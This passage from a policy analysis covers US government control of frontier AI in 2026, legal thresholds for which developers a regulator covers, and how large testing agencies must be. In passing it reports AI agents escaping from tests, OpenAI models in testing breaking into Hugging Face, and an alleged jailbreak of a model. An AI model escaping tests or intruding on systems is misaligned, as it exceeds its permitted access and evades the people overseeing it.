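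No court ruled on these arguments before the shutdown ended. The export-control statute exempts most of the department's decisions from the usual rules for challenging an agency, so a company would mainly have to argue that officials had exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. Legion Legaltech, a private company, sued on 23 June, but Anthropic chose to negotiate.

In late June the government let a group of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing the bureau's evaluation of the risks the models "now presented" (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Access returned the next day (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

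Anthropic had made several promises about security to get the controls lifted, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. One was to expand the government's access to models before release, GovCon Wire reports, although the executive order had made such access voluntary. Kessler then told the House committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the order's procedure. This testimony is the best evidence that companies could now be penalized for refusing voluntary testing, because Kessler was the official in charge of those tools.

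### GPT-5.6 and the September accord

The same month, the government asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, and OpenAI delayed the wider launch, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). The government issued no public order, so a court had nothing to review.

OpenAI also had to hold back its model at the administration's request, even though it was on good terms with the Pentagon and had signed its own contract for classified work. This suggests that the administration was not simply punishing Anthropic, although there was some reason to suspect so, since Hegseth celebrated the June letter as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. Officials say that before sending the letter, they had asked Anthropic to pause too. If so, the two companies received similar requests, and Anthropic got an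 order after it refused. That is less vindictive than a personal feud, but it also means that the requests were not really optional.

*Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that executives at frontier companies told Politico they found this improvised oversight more damaging than anything the Biden administration had proposed. The executives have an interest in saying so, because a predictable federal procedure would suit them. Still, a company planning a launch can prepare for a 30-day test far more easily than for a letter that takes effect the same evening.

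In September, after the summer's reports of AI agents escaping from tests, the White House turned to a voluntary safety pact with the companies, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under it, Trump asked them for "tremendous self-policing". The administration has not explained how it will monitor compliance, according to an Associated Press article carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The accord is the lightest of the year's measures, but after June the companies knew what the government could do if it was dissatisfied with them.

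### Who directs the government's testers

An informal system depends heavily on the people who judge the models. CAISI has a budget of only $10 million a year, and it went through two directors in 2026, the first lasting a few days and the second a few months. It also stopped publishing reports on how safely particular models performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

In October the administration planned to move three senior officials from the federal AI testing centre to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November the Associated Press, citing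 two unnamed former officials, reported that the centre's officials had been told to report informally to a White House office. That account fits what the White House official had said a month earlier.

One reasonable argument for the change is that testers who work close to the president are more likely to be heard and might get more money. But political staff could soften a finding about a company they favour or exaggerate one about a company they dislike. Without published reports, nobody outside government could tell whether that had happened.

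Intelligence agencies have also gained influence. The NSA sets the classified threshold, and in October Trump made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his AI czar. The NSA's involvement makes sense because it knows more about hacking than almost any other part of government. But Goldstein's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers with the agency to help with offensive operations. An agency that uses AI models in such operations might prefer to keep the strongest ones from the public for reasons unrelated to safety. There is no public evidence that such a preference affected any decision in 2026.

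The table compares the year's main measures. Only the first had both a published statutory test and a court ruling on whether officials had met it.

| Measure | Legal basis | Published standard | Route of appeal | Role of intelligence agencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain label | Two legal designations | Definition in statute | Federal courts | None disclosed |
| Order of 2 June | President's authority over departments | None; threshold is classified | None created | NSA sets the threshold |
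| Fable and Mythos letter | Export-control law | None for AI models | Licence application, negotiation or a limited court challenge | None disclosed |
| GPT-5.6 request | None announced | None | Nothing formal to challenge | None disclosed |
| September accord | Voluntary agreement | Companies' promises | None needed | None disclosed |
| CAISSI's new reporting line | Internal management | None | None for developers | Intelligence director coordinates AI policy |

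### Whether a regulator would have behaved differently

Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, opposes official approval of AI models and expects it to bring regulatory capture, political favouritism and legal uncertainty. Yet he argues in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (2026) that the informal system, which he calls "a licensing system in disguise", may be worse. An agency created by Congress would have to give public reasons for its decisions, let companies and scientists respond, and stay within its legal powers. In Fable's case, the company negotiated in private, the public learned of the alleged jailbreak from the press, and outsiders did not know what had made the model too dangerous in June or safe enough in July.

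This criticism carries more weight coming from an opponent of licensing. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher on the other side of the debate who wants federal legislation, reaches a similar view. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) accepts that restricting Fable may have been justified, but objects that the government had to improvise with powers designed for other purposes and gave the company no due process. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, likewise considers the testing programme voluntary "in name only".

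The informal system doesn't prevent capture either. One phone call from Sacks stopped the May order. In Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026), Mike Masnick argues that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz supported Trump largely because he gave them access. They had complained that President Biden would not meet them and spoke warmly of a three-hour dinner with Trump. A small developer without such contacts has little chance of influencing decisions officials make in private.

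The opposite reading is that politicians would use a regulator just as they used export law. Londoño himself thinks an AI version of the Food and Drug Administration would probably punish companies that the government disliked. The same people might even be in charge, because the FRONTIER Act would put its new Under Secretary in the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, signed the June letter. Bullock acknowledges that Lutnick has seemed sceptical about AI safety. Bullock wants the legal structure in place for a future government that takes the subject more seriously, but a future government with worse motives would inherit the same structure.

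The court cases give modest support to the argument for formal rules. Anthropic defeated one of the Pentagon's designations because a judge could check it against a statute, whereas in June the company had to bargain. But in the other case the appeals court accepted the Pentagon's national security concerns, and judges might also defer to a regulator that cited secret evidence.

The administration can fairly answer that its method was quick. The models were unavailable within hours and available again in less than three weeks, while the Pentagon litigation was still going on in September. Kessler also told the committee that more regulation does not necessarily mean more national security. Members of both parties were unconvinced. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked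 whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies instead of paying for more enforcement.

The United States in 2026 is enough to show that a government can control AI without an AI regulator. This one case can't show that a regulator would have been fairer, because nobody can observe how the same officials would have acted with one in place. The events of 2026 also followed an unusual jump in hacking ability and mostly concerned two companies. The same alarm might have led to a different response in a country with narrower export laws, or under a president less inclined to bargain with individual firms.

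State control also did not become surveillance of the public in 2026. The government pressured companies, but none of these measures is known to have given officials records about ordinary users. The nationality rule came closest, and would have done so if Anthropic had checked who its users were instead of shutting the models down.

Unless Congress restricted them, officials would keep the powers they used in 2026 even after a new regulator was created. The Commerce Department could still send a secret letter the day after the regulator approved a model, and the Pentagon could still blacklist the model's developer. A company would then face both the formal procedure and the informal one. To avoid that, the law creating the regulator would also have to say when officials may use export controls against a model that the public can already use.

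## Deciding which developers are covered and how heavily

In 2026 American officials restrained AI companies one at a time, by letter or private request. A law that creates a regulator, however, has to specify in advance which companies it covers. If it covers too many, start-ups and universities pay for lawyers instead of research, and officials waste time on harmless models. But a law that covers too few can leave the developer of a dangerous model with no safety duties.

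Nobody can reliably measure danger itself, so officials have to base a threshold on something they can measure, which may track the danger only loosely. A good measure is one that developers can know early, experts agree how to calculate, and outsiders can check. Bommasani and colleagues point out that most risks rise gradually, whereas a threshold puts every developer on one side of a line or the other.

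Outside checks matter because a company may decide that a law doesn't apply to it. New York City requires employers to publish bias audits of some automated hiring tools, but largely leaves employers to judge whether the rule covers them. In 2024 Lucas Wright and colleagues examined 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. Some of the others may not have used such tools, but outsiders couldn't tell which.

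### What a law could measure

Most legislators have chosen to set the threshold by training compute, which a developer can estimate in advance. But different kinds of model need very different amounts of compute, so a single threshold can cover a harmless video generator and miss a smaller model trained on dangerous biological data. Distillation can also give a small model abilities that its own training compute doesn't reflect. Bommasani and colleagues recommend using compute, if at all, as an easy first filter for finding developers that deserve a closer look.

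Revenue shows whether a company can afford to comply, and accountants already check it, but it is a poor guide to danger. A revenue threshold could cover an old industrial company that is only experimenting with AI and miss a laboratory that has raised billions but sells nothing. Bommasani and colleagues warn against generic measures of company size, citing DeepSeek, a small Chinese company whose models became very influential.

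Spending on AI development is a better sign of ambition than revenue, because a company usually pays for a frontier model before it earns anything from it. But a threshold based only on spending would cover a self-driving car maker that spends billions on software that can't design a weapon, and it would miss a company that copies the leaders cheaply.

A threshold based on measured capability, such as a model's score on a hacking test, comes closest to the purpose of the law. But nobody knows the score until the model exists, which is too late for any duty that should apply during training. Experts also disagree about which tests to trust. The classified threshold that the NSA sets under the June executive order is a capability threshold.

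The number of users measures how many people depend on a model. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, imposes its heaviest duties on those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. For frontier AI, this measure would cover a popular but harmless chatbot but not a model that a company uses only internally. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July, for example, were still in testing. Developers also cannot count the users of a model whose weights anyone can download.

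### The case for regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should cover large developers rather than try to identify dangerous models. Their main example is OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that worked through problems at length before answering and beat other frontier models at mathematics and coding. The much smaller o1-mini also outperformed many of them in both areas, though it almost certainly fell below the training threshold of 10^26 operations in SB 1047, California's vetoed bill. Some of these models' ability came from the computing they used to answer each question, which a training threshold doesn't count.

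Training compute is also hard to define. A developer may use one model to write practice problems for another, and lawmakers have to decide whether the compute used to write those problems counts. They also have to decide how to treat a failed run that the developer restarts, or a model that keeps learning after its release. Each decision changes which models exceed the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect companies to favour definitions that keep their models below it, and regulators to respond with intrusive audits of training records that don't improve safety.

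A law that regulates each model separately could fail to cover dangers that don't come from any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. Hundreds of small models working together might also be more dangerous than one large model.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare drug regulation with banking. A drug doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so governments can approve each product. But a bank's products can become risky overnight if the bank fails, so governments supervise the bank. A frontier model in daily use resembles the bank's products, because its safety depends on how well the developer keeps guarding, monitoring and updating it.

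Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. It would have covered OpenAI and therefore o1-mini, whatever the model's size. They also expect a spending threshold to need fewer changes than one based on models, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models do.

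A threshold of $1 billion in annual spending would miss a company that builds a dangerous model for less. This matters less if the law is mainly meant to help officials learn about new dangers early, since the biggest spenders will usually reach them first. But if a small company finds a much cheaper method, officials would have no view of the first dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal therefore deals well with risks that arise inside large companies but poorly with surprises from outside them.

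They make a more convincing case against thresholds based on dangerous abilities. Such a threshold, like the fear of lawsuits, gives developers a reason not to look for these abilities. A government that ran its own tests could avoid some of this problem, but it would first need to know which models to test.

### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The FRONTIER Act, a bill that the U.S. House of Representatives received in July, combines a compute threshold with financial criteria. It applies only to companies that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations. How heavy a company's duties are then depends on its revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months.

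| Tier | Who belongs to it | Duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone above 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new or substantially modified model; report safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending | Publish and follow a safety plan; undergo a yearly compliance audit; report every three months on risks from internal use; register and pay a fee |
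| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending | Hire a licensed verification organisation; respond to its recommendations within 14 days; publish a redacted copy of each assessment; undergo extra assessments on request |

Companies in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it. A company that newly qualifies as large has 90 days to comply, or until a year after the law takes effect if that is later.

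Trahan has since published a revised version. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that Obernolte has not formally joined it and that it no longer overrides stronger state laws. The tiers described here are from the July version.

An earlier draft from June had no spending test and counted a developer as large if its revenue the previous year was more than $500 million, according to Roll Call (2026). The July figures average only about $17 million in revenue and $333 million in AI spending a year, so they reach much younger companies. The duties would not all be new to these companies, because the June draft's main requirements largely mirrored state frontier laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

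The bill's spending test counts money regardless of how the company's accountants classify it, which closes one easy way to avoid the test. A developer must also include the revenue and spending of its affiliates, but the bill defines an affiliate only by control "through an intermediary". Read literally, this could exclude a subsidiary that the developer owns directly, creating another way to avoid the test. This is probably a drafting error, and adding "directly or" before the phrase would fix it.

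### Five developers under the bill

Suppose a university trains a model with 10^25 operations. At the prices used earlier for a frontier training run, the computing would cost about $13 million. The university would have no duties, since the model is at a tenth of the threshold. It could train ten such models and still have no duties, because the threshold applies to each model separately.

A start-up with no revenue that has spent $800 million and trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations belongs to the lowest tier. It must report safety incidents, but it doesn't need a safety plan, an auditor or a registration. It has to publish a report about the model only if it releases it. That report must list the risk assessments the company carried out under its safety plan, but companies in this tier aren't required to have a plan, so it could have very little to disclose.

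A developer with no revenue would stay in the lowest tier even after spending $20 billion, because both higher tiers also require revenue. Safe Superintelligence, for example, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had reportedly raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without a product to sell. King, who otherwise praises the bill, calls this a loophole in the top tier. He would count a developer as very large if it passed either the revenue test or the spending test.

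King's change would cover the rich laboratory, but also a retailer with $5 billion in sales that had trained one frontier model as an experiment. Dropping the revenue test would work better, because a company that has spent $10 billion on AI can afford an assessor even if it has no customers.

A mid-sized firm with $400 million in revenue, $2 billion in AI spending over three years and a model the same size as the start-up's would count as large. It would need a safety plan and a yearly audit, but nobody would have to judge whether the plan was good enough. California's SB 53 would treat this firm more lightly, because the firm's revenue is below that law's $500 million threshold.

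A company with $150 billion in revenue and $60 billion in AI spending over three years falls in the top tier. Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI, would almost certainly be in it too. Microsoft and Amazon probably would be as well, if their own models have crossed the compute threshold. Complying with the bill's heaviest duties would be a small expense for these companies.

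The last and hardest case is a firm with $20 million in revenue that downloads an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and adapts it to legal work with another 10^22. The extra computing costs about $13,000. The bill counts the original training run together with any fine-tuning "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". This could mean that the firm has now trained a frontier model and must publish reports and disclose incidents, or that only the original developer used enough computing to qualify.

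Thousands of small firms adapt open models, so counting them as developers would turn a law aimed at a few companies into one that covers much of the software industry. Many of these firms couldn't describe the original training because they had no part in it. The bill tells the new Under Secretary to define a "substantial modification" of a model, but that term mainly concerns how a company deploys a model. A rule about it might not settle who counts as the developer, so Congress should specify that in the bill.

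### Europe's lower line

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and can argue that its model is an exception. Unless the Commission agrees, the developer must test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The act has no revenue test to exempt small companies, but it does exempt models built solely for scientific research.

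The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold based on its size, training data, test results or reach, including whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can warn it about models that the threshold misses. Bommasani and colleagues point to this flexibility as a way to deal with the weaknesses of any single measure, but it also means that a developer below the threshold can't be sure of staying exempt.

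Europe is also clearer about firms that adapt other companies' models. Under guidelines from July 2025, such a firm generally takes on a developer's responsibilities only if it uses more than a third as much computing as the original training did. For a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, the threshold is almost 7 × 10^25, thousands of times more than the legal software firm used.

The table compares the three approaches, assuming that each developer spends evenly over three years and offers its model in Europe.

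| Developer | FRONTIER Act | EU AI Act | Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample line |
|---|---|---|---|
| University, exactly 10^25 operations | Not covered | Just below the presumption | Not covered |
| Start-up, no revenue, $800 million spent | Lowest tier | Presumed systemic risk | Not covered |
| Mid-sized firm, $2 billion spent | Large | Presumed systemic risk | Not covered |
| Giant, $60 billion spent | Very large | Presumed systemic risk | Covered |
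| Firm that adapts an open model | Unclear | Not treated as the model's developer | Not covered |

Nobody knows exactly how many models exceed each threshold, because many developers don't publish their training compute. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 operations, and only a few appeared to exceed 10^26. That year, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would exceed the American one. There are fewer companies than models because each company trains several. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier.

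The EU AI Act's threshold for systemic risk already looks too low. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, probably exceeded it, and few people would now call a model of that ability a systemic risk. However, the Act lets the Commission raise or lower the threshold as technology improves.

### Why the American line could only go up

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary may raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. At least every two years, the Under Secretary must consider whether an increase is justified and publish the reasons. Any increase would take effect at least 180 days after the final rule.

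Under the July bill, only Congress could extend the law to smaller models, which partly addresses the critics' fear that a regulator's reach would keep growing. The summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan gives no reason for the restriction. The most likely explanation is that legislators wanted to reassure small developers.

The restriction is hard to reconcile with the bill's instructions. The Under Secretary must set each threshold at the level that best separates dangerous developers from harmless ones, taking account of more efficient training methods, which are often a reason to lower the compute threshold. If training efficiency triples each year, as Epoch AI's central estimate implies, then in about two years a developer could use 10^25 operations to match a model that takes 10^26 today. The first review would be due at roughly that time, and the Under Secretary could conclude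 that the threshold was too high but have no power to lower it.

King wants officials to be able to raise or lower the compute threshold. He also suggests that a model should count as a frontier model under the law if it either crosses that threshold or scores high enough on any of several tests chosen by the Commerce Department. LawAI, a legal research institute, wrote in its comments on a draft of the California report that a compute threshold may catch models that turn out to be harmless, miss smaller ones that turn out to be dangerous, or do both.

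If some large models are harmless while some small ones are dangerous, no single threshold can separate them. Raising the threshold exempts more of the harmless large models but misses more of the dangerous small ones, and lowering it does the reverse. Bommasani and colleagues therefore want regulators to be able to replace the measure itself as well as adjust the threshold. The July bill gives the Under Secretary no such power.

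As a compromise, Congress could protect small developers and still let the law keep up with more efficient training methods by allowing officials to lower the compute threshold only for companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI in the previous three years. The law could then cover a rich company that used an efficient new method without covering a university that had the same model. Officials would still miss a dangerous model from a low-budget imitator, but they would have no reason to search people's homes for one.

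The provision for raising the threshold also needs to be corrected, because it refers to lettered subsections of the bill's definitions, which are numbered. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists broken cross-references among the bill's unfinished details. A court could probably work out what Congress meant, but a company that wanted to delay a new rule could use the error to challenge it.

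### Companies that stay just below the line

Economists call it bunching when companies stay just below a threshold. The best-known example comes from France, where a company with 50 employees has long faced many duties that one with 49 does not, including setting up a works council. In 2012, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that France had 2.4 times as many companies with 49 employees as with 50.

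In a 2016 study, Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen used French company records from 1995 to 2007 to estimate that the rules cost companies the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. They put the total loss at about 3.4% of GDP with France's fairly rigid wages, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. These estimates depend on an economic model, but they suggest that a threshold can harm an economy well beyond the companies that have to comply.

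Some of the bunching may be misreporting. Philippe Askenazy, Thomas Breda and Vladimir Pecheu later found evidence that French companies near the line understated their number of employees. An AI developer that undercounts its computing would hide the risk of its model without the small reduction in risk that comes from training a smaller one.

Spain has a special tax unit that monitors companies with more than €6 million in reported revenue. Miguel Almunia and David Lopez-Rodriguez found that companies clustered just below that figure to avoid the extra monitoring. The Spanish case is closer to AI regulation than the French one, because crossing the line mainly brings a company more attention from inspectors.

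How much AI developers would bunch just below the threshold depends on what they would lose. A developer that stops a run at 9.9 × 10^25 operations instead of 1.1 × 10^26 avoids every duty in the FRONTIER Act and uses a tenth less computing. If efficiency triples each year, it would make up that loss in only about five weeks. A developer already planning a run near the threshold might well accept that. But it would also have to give up further training, because the bill adds later fine-tuning to the total.

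The leading developers have much less reason to hold back. If its rivals train with 10^27 operations, a company that stays below 10^26 would be about two years behind. The upper tiers are also unlikely to distort companies' decisions much. Even if a verification organisation charged $50 million a year, the fee would be 1.5% of the yearly AI spending of a company that had just become very large, and hardly any company would turn away customers to avoid it.

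Developers just behind the frontier are therefore the most likely to keep their models just below a threshold. Having several tiers weakens the incentive to do this, because a company that crosses the first threshold takes on only light duties. The European approach also weakens it, because the Commission can still designate a model for its abilities when its training compute falls just below 10^25 operations.

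### What breaking the rules would cost

Thresholds also affect how much a penalty hurts. The FRONTIER Act would let a court fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its reporting and assessment duties, and each day would count as a new violation. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Take the giant from the earlier example, with $50 billion in yearly revenue. The maximum European fine is $1.5 billion. A single violation of the FRONTIER Act would have to continue for 1,500 days, more than four years, to cost as much:

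$1 million × 1,500 days = 3% × $50 billion = $1.5 billion

If the giant reported an incident ten days late, its maximum American fine would be $10 million, or less than two hours' revenue. If it ignored a duty for a whole year, the maximum would be $365 million, about 0.7% of its revenue. Several violations at once would multiply these fines, but the company might still find it cheaper to pay than to delay a profitable launch.

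For a small company the comparison reverses, and the American fine can be the larger one. A developer with $100 million in yearly revenue faces a maximum European fine of €15 million, about $17 million at $1.15 to the euro. The American maximum for one continuing violation would pass that on the eighteenth day and equal the company's yearly revenue after 100 days. A start-up with no revenue could run out of money because it failed to publish a report. These are maximums, and a court could set much lower fines, but the bill threatens small developers more than the large ones it is mainly about.

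Registration has its own penalty of only $10,000 a day, which the giant earns in about six seconds. The Attorney General might be able to seek the larger fine too, because the registration duty is in the same section as the reporting duties. More importantly, the Attorney General can ask a court to order a company to comply. A company that defied the order would be in contempt of court, which even a giant couldn't treat as a business expense.

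A daily fine that grew with a company's size would suit both large and small companies better. Under European competition law, the European Commission can already fine a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it fails to obey a decision. At that maximum, the giant would pay about $6.8 million a day and the company with $100 million in revenue about $14,000. A developer with no revenue would pay nothing, so the law would need to base its fine on spending instead.

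## How large an agency, and what other regulators show

Thresholds and fines do little if the agency enforcing them has too few people to check what developers are doing. Unlike the American and British testing bodies, the EU's AI Office can compel developers to cooperate, but only about 40 of its staff work on the safety of the most capable models.

### Staff and budgets today

Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion for the 2026 fiscal year, including $10 million for CAISI, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). The think tank IFP estimates CAISI's working budget at about $15 million, which includes part of a federal loan. It also estimates that one technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads, so $10 million would pay for about 28 people and leave nothing for computing. ABC News reports that CAISI has no permanent director.

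Several people in Washington want the centre to grow. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in January that it could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). In June a House committee advanced a bill by Representative Obernolte that would establish the centre in law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Gates and Szakal told NIST's advisers in *NIST Budget Update* (2026) that the president's budget request would raise the centre's funding from $11 million to $28 million. But the same request would cut the laboratory budget of NIST, which houses the centre, from $844 million to $729 million.

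Britain's AI Security Institute is much larger, with about 250 employees in August 2025, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Its parent department, DSIT, says the institute now has more than 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 models. DSIT plans to give the institute £60 million a year until 2030.

The EU's AI Office had more than 140 staff this year, including over 40 in its safety unit, according to a Commission reply to a member of the European Parliament, reported in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. In July, Stan's (2026) *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* gave a slightly lower figure for the unit. The Commission was then adding 38 people to the office, according to McNeil's (2026) *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*. In October, Uuk's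 (2026) *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* summarised New York Times reporting that staff and budget limits had hampered enforcement.

| Body | Staff | Money | Can it compel a developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (US) | Its budget would pay for about 28 | $10 million a year | No |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | About 250 in 2025 | £60 million a year (about $80 million) | No |
| AI Office (EU) | More than 140, about 40 of them on safety | €46.5 million in starting funds | Yes |

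Money is only part of Europe's problem. Transformer reported in 2025 that the AI Office advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, took months to hire anyone and could employ only EU citizens. The British institute paid more than the usual civil service rates and accepted almost any nationality for many technical jobs, and at least two people had left the AI Office to join it. A report by the think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

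### How many models an agency could test

The number of assessors an agency needs depends on how many models arrive and how thoroughly it tests each one. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, counts roughly five frontier developers in the United States. Suppose each releases five models a year that need a new test. That is a reasonable guess, since OpenAI alone has released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 in 2026. Suppose also that a thorough test takes 12 assessors four weeks, or 48 assessor-weeks:

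25 releases × 48 assessor-weeks = 1,200 assessor-weeks a year

After holidays and training, one person works about 44 weeks a year, so the agency needs about 28 full-time assessors. It also needs people to build new tests, write standards and run the office. If those jobs take half the staff, the agency needs about 55 people, who would cost roughly $19 million a year.

The table applies the same assumptions to CAISI's current budget, the president's request, and the $84 million that IFP thinks the centre needs to do everything the administration has asked of it. The figures are upper limits because they leave out the cost of computing and contractors.

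| Yearly budget | Staff | Staff available for testing | Thorough tests a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 28 | 14 | 12 |
| $28 million | 80 | 40 | 36 |
| $84 million | 240 | 120 | 110 |

With $10 million, CAISSI could thoroughly test about half of the 25 releases. If every model had to be tested before release, 13 would still be waiting at the end of the first year, and the last of them would wait another 13 months. With $28 million, it could keep up comfortably on average.

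But releases come in clusters. *AISN #77*, a July newsletter (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), covers new models from OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Meta. Testing three models at once would take 36 assessors, which the $28 million budget could just about fund. The work would also multiply if the law covered internal models and major updates. A hundred tests a year would need about 220 staff and $76 million, not far below IFP's figure.

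These results depend heavily on the invented figure of 48 assessor-weeks. Current tests are often much shorter. According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the British institute had three working days with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and CAISI had a one-week window. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, declined to give a formal assessment of the same model because proper experiments would have taken too long. If 12 people spend one week on each model, even today's CAISI could test all 25. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by early May, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. An agency that is too small can therefore hide its shortage of staff by testing each model less.

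### What happens when the time runs out

In June OpenAI proposed requiring the most capable models to undergo a government test before release. The testers could recommend changes but not block the release. If they missed a legal deadline because they lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

Khan's main finding is that such a requirement is effective only to the extent that the testers have the capacity to carry it out. If the 14 assessors in the example receive three models in the same month, they can test one thoroughly, and the other two are released untested. A developer could also deliberately launch in a busy month, or give the testers incomplete access until the testing period runs out. The law could prevent the second tactic by starting the testing period only when the testers have everything they need.

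A licence has the opposite weakness of holding back models that might be harmless. Senator Adam Schiff's new MONITOR Act would require official approval before an advanced model is released, Hashim and colleagues report. With the same 14 assessors, two models would have to wait. Khan suggests giving testers a limited extension when they miss a deadline, which is a sensible compromise as long as it can't be repeated indefinitely.

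Khan also questions the usual plan of certifying private assessors. That approach makes sense when officials can't handle all the assessments, but with only five developers, the government can do them directly. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's new Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, so they will all be recruiting from an already small pool at once.

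Britain is debating whether the body that tests AI should also regulate it. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, proposed a flexible regulator for the most advanced AI development. In a later essay, *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie takes seriously the concern that companies would share less with the AI Security Institute if it could punish them. He would keep the two bodies separate and limit the information they share, as Britain does in financial services. This protects companies' willingness to be candid, but the two bodies would compete for the same few experts, and a regulator that doesn't see the test results would have to repeat some of the work.

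### Nuclear power and slow approval

Opponents of licensing often cite the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which must approve a reactor before anyone can build or run it. NuScale, a company developing small reactors, applied for approval of its design at the end of 2016. It said preparing the application had taken two million hours of work and cost more than $500 million. The NRC's staff finished their technical review in 2020, but the NRC did not issue the final certification until January 2023. By then NuScale was already seeking approval for a more powerful version.

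The NRC's funding model adds to the burden. By law the agency recovers nearly all its budget from the companies it regulates, partly by charging more than $300 an hour for reviews. An applicant therefore pays more when the agency is slow, and can't know the final bill in advance.

Whether the NRC caused the decline of American reactor building is disputed. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, but the NRC opened only in January 1975. Growth in electricity demand had slowed after the 1973 oil crisis, and borrowing had become expensive. Critics can reply that the NRC's predecessor had already been tightening the rules. In 2020 Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found that "soft" costs such as supervising workers accounted for more than half of the rise in plant costs from 1976 to 1987. Safety rules explained only part of the later increase in the cost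 of containment buildings. But regulation can raise soft costs too, because an inspector who orders changes halfway through construction creates more work to supervise.

The newest American reactors suggest that approval was a smaller problem than construction. The NRC took about four years to license two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The owners then took more than 11 years to finish both, at more than twice the original cost estimate.

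A four-year review is tolerable for a reactor that will run for 60 years, but even the 18-month limit that President Trump set for reactor decisions in May 2025 would be far too long for a frontier model. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's example is therefore a strong argument against letting an AI regulator run open-ended reviews and charge by the hour, but a much weaker one against a short test with a fixed deadline.

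### Aviation and delegated inspection

The FAA, the US aviation regulator, authorises some of a manufacturer's own employees to check new airliner designs on its behalf, because the company has far more engineers who understand the aircraft than the FAA does. Under this system, US passenger airlines went almost 16 years without a major fatal crash, from February 2009 until a collision over Washington in January 2025. Better engines, pilot training and independent accident investigations also contributed, so it's unclear from this record how much of the safety was due to the FAA.

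The Boeing 737 MAX showed how delegation can fail. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated to Boeing 79 of the 91 plans for certifying the aircraft, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees in the delegated programme. During development, Boeing greatly increased the power of an automatic system that pushed the aircraft's nose down, and key FAA staff did not fully understand the change. The system contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

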